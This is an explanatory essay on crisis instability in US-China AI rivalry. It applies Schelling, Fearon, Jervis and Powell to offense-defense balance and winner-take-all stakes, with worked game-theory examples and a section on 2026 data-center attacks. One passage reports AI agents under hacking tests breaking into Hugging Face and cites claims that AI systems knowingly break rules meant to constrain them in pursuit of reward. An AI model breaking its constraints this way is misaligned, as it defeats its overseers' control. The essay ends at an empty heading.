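# Winner-take-all stakes and the offense-defense balance as sources of crisis instability in AI rivalry

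## What is crisis instability, and what is disputed about AI?

Crisis instability exists when at least one side in a tense confrontation expects to do better by striking first than by waiting. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War to explain how two nuclear powers might end up in a war that neither wanted. Researchers now apply it to rivalry over advanced AI, especially between the United States and China, but they disagree about where the danger would come from. Some point to how easily one state could attack another's weapons or AI program, while others point to how large and lasting the winner's gains would be.

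Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, each have a large AI program. B's intelligence service reports that A is about a year away from a system that can do most AI research on its own, and that A will then pull ahead for good. B could spend more to try to get there first, drop safety tests to save a few months, or try to steal A's model. It could ask A to promise never to use the lead against it, but A would have little reason to keep the promise once B was too weak to enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger cannot bind itself to honor it later. B could also try to stop A's program by hacking it, wrecking the substation that feeds its main data center or, at the extreme, launching missiles. A's leaders can foresee all this and must decide whether to wait for B to act.

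### Racing and striking

Race stability means that neither side gains by speeding up its own program or cutting safety to get ahead, for example by spending more or dropping safety tests. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a tense moment, for example with sabotage or missiles. Theft counts as racing because it helps the thief without stopping the rival.

Both terms come from nuclear strategy. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, credits the first full theory of crisis stability to Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling saw that if a first strike could destroy many of the other side's weapons, the fear of being struck might push a state to strike first. He thought this fear could tip a relationship already strained for other reasons into war, but not that it was the usual cause of war. For Acton, arms races and first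 strikes come from the same anxiety on different timescales. A state that worries about its missiles can launch them within minutes, put them on alert within days, or build more of them over years. In early 1962 Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, which partly explains the Soviet decision to send missiles to Cuba.

With AI, racing can more easily occur without crisis instability, because much of the racing has little to do with fear of attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, gives an example in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Chinese leaders might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American firms reach the frontier first, taking what research they can through espionage, and betting that China can put the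 technology to use better than the Americans do. American firms would still be racing, and China would be hurrying to copy and deploy the technology, but Beijing would not want to bomb the laboratories it was learning from. Mueller presents this only as a possibility.

Much of the formal work models only racing. In a RAND model of competition over AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks), states choose whether to accelerate, weighing the gain from being first against the dangers of hurrying, which include great-power war. Despite its title, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is also about racing, since the preemptive move is to deploy AGI before the rival does.

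Preemption means striking because one thinks the rival is about to strike, while a preventive attack means striking now because one expects the rival to be much stronger later. If B fires because it sees A fueling missiles, it preempts. If B fires because A's next model will finish training in the spring, it attacks preventively, and A may have had no intention of attacking. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that preemptive war may be lawful but preventive war usually is not. He considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to an AGI race, and adds that the leader might attack to keep rivals from catching up. Acton's definition of crisis instability covers only the fear that the other side is about to strike. The wider definition works better here because Acton's would leave out a raid by B on A's training run, which is the event that most worries people who write about AI.

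### What there is to attack and what there is to win

A frontier AI program depends on physical infrastructure at specific sites, including data centers, the advanced chips inside them, and a large supply of electricity. It produces model weights, the numbers a system learns in training and needs to work. Mueller's list of possible targets includes chip foundries, power lines, the models themselves, and the people who build them. The means of attack include long-range missiles, hacking, sabotage, and assassination. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which ties the AI contest to a dispute over the island that could start a war by itself. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares clusters of data centers with the airfields and silos on Cold War target lists, and suggests that a rival might also stir up local anger against data centers and the power and water projects that serve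 them.

The first physical attacks on data centers came in 2026. According to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), Iran and the United States had attacked at least five in the Gulf region by early August. Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain in April and again in July, and its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates were still offline in mid-September. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA likened data centers to giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, which owners can do little to harden against bombs and drones. Operators instead rely on redundancy, so that when one site fails, another usually takes over its data and computing.

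These attacks are good evidence that the buildings are cheap to hit, but poor evidence about what starts a war, because one was already under way. Iran attacked to cause economic damage and because it objected to Amazon's work for the American military, not to stop a rival from building better AI. Destroying a building would also not have set a rival back for long if copies of the model weights were safe elsewhere.

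The prize is what the winner of an AI race gains over the loser, including how long the gain lasts. People who expect a very large prize usually argue that AI systems able to do AI research will build better systems, which will do the research faster. The first state to start this loop might reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) while its rivals were still some months behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers saw at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast. Mueller sorts the hoped-for gains into offensive power that nobody can resist, defenses that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive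 economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. A state with enough of these would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals could resist it.

A contest is winner-take-all if the loser gets nothing, or almost nothing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another model of racing, measures this with a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where finishing first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Decisiveness is how surely a small lead in resources or capability turns into victory, and it is separate from the size of the prize. A hundred-meter sprint for a small purse is highly decisive, while two states could compete for an enormous prize in a contest where luck mattered more than a few months' lead.

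Skeptics doubt that the prize is so large. The political scientist James Fearon, also in Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not undo mutual nuclear vulnerability. A country with AGI could still not safely invade a nuclear power, and a nuclear power could answer threats by raising the risk of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the speed of the takeover. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a state that had only today's systems, but rivals will be advancing too, and the same AI may give no decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. Spies can also steal models, and present security would not stop a determined state. The lead would then be contestable, meaning that rivals could expect to close, copy or offset it. The race might also have no winner if people lose control of AI, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct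 it.

### Two explanations and what they predict

One explanation of crisis instability starts with the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending against attack. Where attack is easy, the side that moves first does much better. The first-strike advantage measures this as a side's chance of prevailing if it strikes first minus its chance if it is struck first. If those chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the advantage is 0.2. Each side knows that the other has made the same calculation, so both get nervous in a tense week, even if neither wants anything the other has.

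The other explanation is based on the stakes. B may have only a poor chance of wrecking A's program, and the attempt may seriously harm B, but B may still prefer that risk to permanent subordination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats preventive war this way, as something that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could cause.

The explanations imply different remedies. If ease of attack drives instability, then burying data centers, spreading computing over many sites and guarding model weights should calm a crisis by making a raid not worth trying. This works only if a raid also takes some resources or carries some risk. Mueller points out that when an attempt requires almost neither, as with some cyberattacks, a tiny chance of success is enough to invite one. If the prize drives instability, hardening does little. It may do harm for a while, since a rival that sees it under way has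 a reason to act before it is finished. A lead that is smaller or shorter, or one that the loser could live with, should help more. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes that the United States decide not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries, even if it came to possess AI that would let it overrun them. The proposal faces the commitment problem, although the paper suggests that merely raising a rival's confidence might be enough to keep it from war.

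The grid below sets out what each explanation leads one to expect.

| | Attack is hard | Attack is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Small prize** | Both explanations: calm. | Ease of attack: unstable, because each side fears a surprise. Prize: mostly calm, because a strike wins little. |
| **Large prize** | Ease of attack: no rush to strike, though the race may be fast. Prize: unstable, because a side that expects to lose for good may take a long shot. | Both explanations: dangerous. |

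Only cases in the top-right and bottom-left cells can distinguish the two explanations. Most warnings about AI describe the bottom right, where the prize is huge and attack is easy, and a crisis there would fit either explanation. The two are hard to separate partly because the same technology can be both the prize and the means of attack. An AI system that could find every hidden submarine is part of the prize until someone builds it, and after that it makes attack easy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on both explanations. They attribute an all-out race to the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" first-mover advantage, and their remedy is to make the AI ecosystem more resilient. If the prize explanation is right, that remedy leaves the motive for an attack in place.

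A third view reverses the right-hand column of the grid, holding that exposure to attack can keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence rested on exposed cities and protected weapons, because each side could always retaliate and neither could shield its own people. Some writers want something similar for AI. The most prominent proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any project that bids for sole AI dominance. If any such project is easy to wreck, nobody can gain sole dominance, and nobody needs to start a war over it. Both camps borrow from the Cold War, but their advice conflicts. Frelinger and Mueller would protect AI infrastructure much as the superpowers protected their submarines, while the logic of MAIM would leave it exposed, as cities were.

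Mueller's chapter lists deliberate vulnerability as one way to reassure a rival, but is cautious about it. It works only if the rival believes it could do enough damage, and the American AI industry would be hard to leave exposed on purpose because it is large, duplicated across many sites and mostly in private hands. A deeper objection is that the vulnerability may not last. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that whoever gets AGI dominates the other side completely, leaving it no credible second strike. A Lowy Institute commentary also argues that nuclear-style deterrence fails in a strict winner-takes-all game. Fearon, who expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring after AGI arrives, would reject the premise. The third view therefore depends on whether the loser of the race could still hurt the winner, which is also disputed in the debate over the size of the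 prize.

### The United States and China in late 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, for the third time that year, in what Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, called a "fragile rapprochement". In September the two governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Shenzhen the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such agreements bear on how a crisis would unfold, while American chip policy bears on the race and how long a lead would last. In the week of the summit the Commerce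 Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. On the prize explanation, Beijing would find that lead hardest to accept, but how much it minds is unclear. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities have Chinese developers competing along other lines of progress as well. China may therefore see less reason to strike over this race.

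## How does ease of attack make a crisis unstable?

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling 1958, a RAND paper later included in *The Strategy of Conflict*) explains how the fear of being struck first could draw two states into a war that neither wanted. Schelling's argument is about striking, and Jervis later built a related one that also covers racing.

### Fear of a surprise attack

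Schelling (1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may suspect that the other is about to shoot, or that the other suspects him of the same, so each has a reason to shoot first.

Schelling used a simple game to show that a small fear of attack does not grow in this way between two fully rational players. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war in which both attack at once is worth 0. A side that catches the other by surprise gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. Each side also knows there is a chance *P* that the other will attack when it should not, through error or irrationality. Holding fire is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5 and *P* is 0.2, a side can expect 0.7 from holding fire (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) and only 0.4 from attacking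 (0.8 × 0.5). If *P* is 0.8, holding fire yields −0.2 and attacking yields 0.1, so both sides attack. Below the threshold, fear adds nothing to the basic risk, because each side can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear.

Fear does feed on itself when people are nervous or warning systems make mistakes. The householder's hand shakes, which frightens the burglar, and the burglar's fear makes the householder more nervous. Governments can fall into the same cycle without panicking. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A government that expects an attack has good reason to demand less proof before acting, so as not to miss a real one, but it will then act on more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to demand less proof too.

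In this game, the size of the prize is *h*, the value of winning, and ease of attack is *Q*, the chance that an attempted surprise succeeds. Schelling shows that peace holds while *P* stays below 1 − *Qh*. Suppose winning is worth three times as much as peace. If *Q* is 0.1, *Qh* is 0.3, and the two sides can tolerate a fairly high risk of accidents. If *Q* is 0.5, *Qh* is 1.5, and each side would attack even if it were certain that the other would not. Either side may then gain by reducing its own ability to surprise its rival, or by paying for the rival's warning system. Schelling compares a side that does this to a distrustful business partner who buys the other a padlock for their shared vault.

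### When no division of the prize will hold

Schelling's players can only attack or hold fire. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) lets them bargain as well, and asks why states would fight when a settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. It illustrates one answer with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person is killed.

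Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth V. War costs them c_A and c_B respectively. A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does. A settlement gives A an amount x and B the remaining V − x.

- A can expect p_f × V − c_A from attacking, so it will keep the settlement only if x is at least that much.
- B wins with chance 1 − p_s if it strikes first, so it can expect (1 − p_s) × V − c_B. It will keep the settlement only if V − x is at least that much, which means that x can be no more than p_s × V + c_B.

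Both conditions can hold only if p_f × V − c_A is no greater than p_s × V + c_B. No peaceful division exists, therefore, when

(p_f − p_s) × V > c_A + c_B.

The left side is the first-strike advantage multiplied by the prize, and the right side is the total cost of war. Fearon sets the prize at 1, so the costs are fractions of it, but keeping the prize as a variable, V, shows the effect of raising it. In this example, war costs each side 15.

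| Prize | p_f and p_s | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 105 | 105 | −10 |
| 200 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 85 | 85 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 499,985 | 499,985 | 30 |

With a first-strike advantage of 0.2, the bargain fails once the prize passes 150. With no first-strike advantage, the room for a bargain always equals the total cost of war, so no prize is large enough to cause preemption. A large prize could still tempt a state into a preventive attack if it expected power to shift against it. Higher costs of war make a bargain possible over larger prizes. If each side expected nuclear retaliation to cost it 500, an advantage of 0.2 would leave room for a bargain over any prize up to 5,000.

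Fearon doubted that preemption often takes this extreme form. Europe's leaders in July 1914 seem to have believed strongly in the benefit of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before the crisis, and first strikes did not worry them until quite late in it. A first-strike advantage more plausibly makes other causes of war more dangerous. In the first row of the table, the bargaining range is 10 instead of 30, so a bluff or a misjudgment can more easily leave the two sides without a deal. Fearon also doubted Schelling's spiral. If each state wanted to attack only because it expected the other to, the two governments ought to be able to resolve the problem by talking, and Powell had argued that rational adversaries would not fall into the spiral at all.

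The condition requires better odds for whoever attacks first, which is only one meaning of "easy to attack". If attacking only takes fewer resources than defending, there is less room for a bargain, but Fearon finds no commitment problem like the gunslingers'. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes riskier for everyone, and states that care most about survival may become more cautious. Warnings about AI often blur these meanings, as well as the difference between preemptive and preventive attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's article to a race for superintelligence, warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state reaches it. Most such wars would be preventive, because the attacker would be acting out of fear of its rival's future strength.

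### Jervis's two questions and four worlds

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, made ease of attack the center of a general theory. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis divides this into two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defense can offset a dollar spent on offense, which matters most for arms race stability. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike or to absorb the other side's blow, which matters for crisis stability.

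Leaders' beliefs about the ease of attack can matter more than the truth. Before the First World War, both sides thought that the first army to move could disrupt the other's mobilization. The armies rushed at each other and soon found that trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Nobody thought that moving first would give navies the same advantage, because everyone knew what mines, submarines and coastal guns could do to an attacking fleet. The fleets therefore prepared to defend themselves.

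Jervis's other variable is whether a state can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Together the two variables define four possible worlds, each with a nuclear example.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to tell offense from defense** | Doubly dangerous, because peaceful states have to act like aggressors. Example: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | A milder security dilemma. Example: both sides rely on well-protected land missiles with one warhead each. |
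| **Easy to tell offense from defense** | Aggression is possible, but an aggressor's weapons give warning. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that the other can hunt down. | Doubly stable. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that nobody can find. |

The superpowers came close to Jervis's first world in the 1950s, when they relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles. He thinks the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood their position, because they would have felt more pressure to strike.

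### Exposed cities and exposed weapons

Under nuclear deterrence, when cities are exposed but enough missiles are protected to strike back, neither side gains by striking first. Jervis counts this as equivalent to a world in which defense has the advantage, although neither side can defend against the missiles. If the missiles are exposed, each side has to use them before it loses them. Schelling compares the two cases to a gunfight. Both men are quick to draw because either can kill the other with a revolver. If each were sure of living long enough to shoot back with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first.

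This is why Schelling regarded a weapon that could kill only people as "profoundly defensive": it gave its owner no reason to strike first. He also thought protecting bombers mattered more than protecting Chicago, because a defense with an even chance of saving the city would be little comfort, while one that saved a good share of the bombers could deter the attack.

Larger arsenals could also make a crisis safer. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the state owns 200, the attacker must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. So an arms race can improve crisis stability even when it fails the test of race stability.

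### What a data center resembles

A data center is like a city in most respects. It is large, hard to hide and valuable to its owner, and destroying it does not stop the owner from firing missiles in return. If A bombs B's data centers and B can still bomb A's, A has gained little by going first, and p_f stays close to p_s. Proposals to deter rivals by threatening sabotage, such as MAIM, rely on data centers being exposed in this way when they assume that sabotage is easy.

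The likeness ends when the computers inside do the fighting. If a state's cyber defenses, missile tracking or control of drones depended on a few large data centers, an enemy that destroyed them first would face a weaker reply. The data centers would then resemble bombers parked in the open. AI might also expose weapons that are now safe. Rendall and colleagues cite fears that it could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or run a perfect missile defense, and add that even unjustified fears of this sort could make states quick to fire. A state that relied on such a system would have to protect the computers that ran it, and its rival would have a strong reason to hit them early.

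The same data center can train a chatbot one month and direct drones the next, and a rival may be unable to tell which it is doing. This puts data centers in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures look alike. Nuclear experience suggests separating the computing a state needs to strike back, then hardening it or spreading it out. Commercial computing could then stay exposed without giving anyone a reason to preempt. It might still invite a preventive attack because, unlike a city, it may be producing the next generation of weapons.

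### What the attacks of 2026 revealed

Iran launched drone swarms at American data centers in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began their war against it, according to Hindustan Times. In July, TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported a claim by Iran's Revolutionary Guards that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. By mid-September, Amazon had told customers of its damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain to move their data to other regions, and had set no date for finishing repairs.

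Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that customers in both countries permanently lost data, so redundancy evidently did not protect everything. A laboratory could likewise lose model weights permanently if it had stored them in only one place. The attacks also seem to have affected investment. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, but by mid-September it had still not signed a lease.

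None of this reveals much about the first-strike advantage, because the loss of some Amazon servers did not stop American forces from hitting back.

Attackers can also get in through networks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident by OpenAI and by METR, an independent evaluator, as evidence that AI systems, in pursuit of reward (the score used to train them), already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. No government ordered the break-in, but a government could hardly count on keeping out a determined foreign intelligence service. Schelling's *P*, the chance of an attack that nobody should have launched, can now include break-ins like this one. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Beijing would have had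 to decide whether Washington was behind it.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

Critics have long complained that ease of attack is too vague to explain anything. According to a commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, scholars became confused about how to measure the offense-defense balance and even about which variables matter. French and British leaders also misjudged the balance, overrating offense before 1914 and defense before 1940.

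A good reply is to ask narrower questions. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, treat a balance as existing only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Rebecca Slayton, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, likewise rejects the claim that cyberspace as a whole favors offense, and would compare only specific operations between specific adversaries. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists general advantages for both sides: attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, but their attacks take time, must get through every layer of defense and risk escalation. On this approach, AI infrastructure has no single balance. Knocking out a server hall in Bahrain is easy, but stopping the American or Chinese AI program is a different task.

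The other standing objection is that the same technology serves both attack and defense. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis concedes that no simple definition works, but thinks that some cases are clear enough. Missile submarines are bad at finding other submarines, so a state that builds many missile submarines but no anti-submarine weapons shows that it is not planning to disarm its rival.

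AI offers fewer such signals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on AI defenses may speed up AI-enabled attacks and shift the offense-defense balance in ways that are hard to predict. Slayton writes that an adversary can easily mistake defensive intelligence gathering on its networks for preparation to attack. Some protective measures, such as backup power, thicker walls and extra copies of model weights, are still easy to recognize and threaten nobody directly, though they may worry a rival who expects their owner to win the race.

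Even a correct measurement of the offense-defense balance might not show how much a state should worry. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modeled two states that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. The states fare best when defense has a strong advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because deterring attack then takes heavy armament. When offense has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. Easy attack therefore still makes a crisis unstable in this model, but the model suggests that a small improvement in defense from that point could leave both sides worse off.

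### How the balance changes as spending grows

Older definitions treated the balance as a fixed ratio of attacker to defender spending. For example, an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million should need $6 million to beat one who spends $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws, growth in spending first helps the attacker and later the defender.

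A wall along half a border does little good, because an attacker can go through the gap, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, because cost was one reason its fortified Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier.

In a simplified case, a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately and equally well. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). If each finds half, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90 percent, it falls back to 9, because the defender has fixed almost all of the flaws.

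AI that finds flaws at low cost moves both sides along this curve, so it could make networks more exposed for some years and then safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that drone swarms may follow the same pattern but that missile defense probably will not. They treat first-strike advantage separately, so their result concerns Jervis's question of how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offense, which matters for arms racing. It matters for the decision to strike only where making attacks more likely to succeed also favors whoever attacks first.

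Defenders who do not spend also cannot reach the safer end of the curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that leading technology firms can be expected to invest in defense, and some already fund speculative AI tools for it, but organizations further behind may not. A frontier laboratory with excellent security may still depend on one of those organizations, such as a local power company.

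## How can a large prize tempt a first move when attack is hard?

Suppose every laboratory and power company had excellent defenses, and striking first gave neither side a military advantage. One side might still choose war if it expected the other to become so strong that no later agreement could protect it. Fearon showed how this can happen even when two governments understand each other perfectly and both prefer peace. Powell's (2006) *War as a Commitment Problem* then traced several kinds of war to the same cause. Both wrote about striking rather than racing, and neither had AI in mind.

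### A promise that nobody can enforce

Here state A is falling behind and state B is gaining, the reverse of the opening example. B offers to share the benefits of its AI permanently if A leaves B's program alone, and B's leaders may mean it. Because of the commitment problem, A gives the offer no weight when it decides whether to attack.

Better communication would not help much, because A, unlike Schelling's householder and burglar, has not misunderstood what its rival intends. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not expect an attack at all. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Had Iraq gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over it because the United States relied on oil. Likewise, a state that lost an AI race might never be invaded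 and still have to accept its rival's terms on trade, territory or the right to build advanced AI of its own.

Ordinary rivals have some reason to keep their promises to each other, because a state that breaks a treaty can lose trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore both its earlier treaties and the penalties for breaking them. Its author thinks that if only one state had superintelligence, it would more likely than not gain such an advantage, though this is only a personal estimate.

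Powell shows that even when rivals cannot divide a prize such as dominance, the underlying problem is one of commitment. If state A would win a war over the prize with probability 0.4, the two states could draw lots with the same odds, and both would be better off because they would avoid the war. The scheme fails because the loser of the draw could refuse to accept the result.

### When no offer is good enough

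A two-period case shows when the problem leads to war. It illustrates the logic of Fearon and Powell, though neither sets it out in exactly this form. A and B have stakes worth V1 to divide now and V2 to divide later. A would win a war with probability p1 now and a lower probability, p2, later. Whoever wins a war now takes both V1 and V2. War costs A c_A and B c_B in either period.

1. If A attacks now, it can expect p1 × (V1 + V2) − c_A.
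2. If A waits, the most that B can hand over now is all of V1.
3. Later, B could get (1 − p2) × V2 − c_B by fighting, and it will not settle for less. The most that A can expect later is the rest, p2 × V2 + c_B.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most V1 + p2 × V2 + c_B to A. No offer can prevent war if attacking is worth more, which is when

(p1 − p2) × V2 > (1 − p1) × V1 + c_A + c_B.

The left side is the fall in A's chance of winning multiplied by the later prize. This is what A loses by waiting. The right side is what peace can offer in return, which is the part of today's stakes that A could not expect to win by fighting plus the war costs that A and its rival avoid. The first-strike advantage appears on neither side because A's chance of winning is p1 whoever shoots first.

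With V1 set at 1, four cases show how the terms work together.

| Case | V2 | p1 | p2 | A's loss from waiting | Today's stakes A could not win | War follows if total costs are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting dominance | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Contestable lead | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strong defense | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Strong defense, huge prize | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

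In the first case, A will fight a war that costs almost a third of everything at stake. In the second, the attack is just as likely to work and the prize is just as large, but A expects to be nearly as strong later, so it can wait. In the third, strong defenses make even a very low-cost war not worth starting. In the fourth, the defenses are just as strong and A will probably lose, but a prize ten times as large makes attacking worthwhile. If fear of a surprise attack were the only cause of crises, there would be no crisis in the fourth case.

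### Why the prize and the ease of attack multiply

The condition multiplies V2 by p1 − p2, so if attacking now gives A no better chance than waiting, the left side is zero or less and no prize is large enough to make A attack. For example, if A has an even chance both now and later, even a prize of a million would not make it attack now. Likewise, if the prize is small, A gains little even from a strike that is sure to work.

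When A expects to be helpless later, p2 is zero and the left side is p1 × V2, the chance that an attack works multiplied by the prize. Doubling the prize then offsets halving the chance. Defenders who compare only the cost of defense with the cost of attack will miss this, because the same defenses may deter a rival that expects a modest gain but not one that expects permanent subordination.

The same arithmetic applies to defenses still under construction. If B plans to bury its data centers next year, which would cut A's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1, A faces the same odds as in the first case until the work is done. B would avoid tempting A by finishing the work quietly or before the prize looks large.

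A fast change in power is more dangerous than a slow one. A slow change gives B more time to compensate A while A is still a threat, which is equivalent to a larger V1. If V1 is 8 instead of 1, the first case ends in peace even if war has no cost, because B can hand over enough now to make up for A's later weakness. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence improved military power only gradually, other states could build their own and keep up. They think it would give a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or sudden leap and also undermined nuclear deterrence.

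Powell finds that a first-strike advantage works through the same mechanism. A state that keeps negotiating when it could attack gives its rival the chance to strike first, which immediately shifts power to the rival. This is why the preemption condition from the previous section has the same general form. The shift takes minutes in a preemptive war and may take years in a preventive one, but in both cases one side would have to trust the other not to use its new strength.

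A larger prize adds to the temptation to move first only if the costs of war do not grow with it. Powell usually assumes that war destroys a fixed share, d, of whatever the two sides are fighting over. If V2 is very large, the two-period condition then reduces to (p1 − p2) × (1 − d) > d, and the size of the prize drops out. With p1 − p2 at 0.1, a war that destroyed more than an eleventh of the prize would not be worth starting, however large the prize. In a war over AI, some costs, such as ruined cities, would not depend on the prize, but others would. For example, wrecking the chip factories in Taiwan would shrink what the winner could do with its victory.

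### What B can do to make its promise hold

The condition assumes that B will leave A as much as it can credibly promise. In Fearon's model, the rising state concedes only enough to prevent a war, so A would later get only p2 × V2 − c_A. A's war costs now reduce its payoff from both attacking and waiting, so they cancel, and war follows whenever (p1 − p2) × V2 is greater than (1 − p1) × V1. The contestable lead in the second case meets this test, since the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. A contestable lead may therefore not calm a rival that expects only the minimum concession.

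B could also put up collateral. If B would lose m by breaking its promise, the most it could credibly leave A later would rise by m, and the cost below which war follows would fall by the same amount. Collateral worth 3.5 would be enough in the first case even if war cost nothing, but the fourth case would need 9.2. *Demonstrating Restraint* reaches a similar result for a state that would dominate completely. In its model, a promise binds an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. Otherwise the state would make the promise and break it once it was dominant.

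Spending money now to show good faith fails for the same reason. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it would spend the money too. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore favors arrangements in which a third party holds something valuable. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough, because AI might make the United States so rich that losing them hardly mattered. The United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

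Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive for preventive war. B might do something similar by sharing chips or models so that p2 stays close to p1. American chip controls have the opposite effect because they lower what China can expect from waiting, even if they prolong the American lead.

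### Uncertain odds

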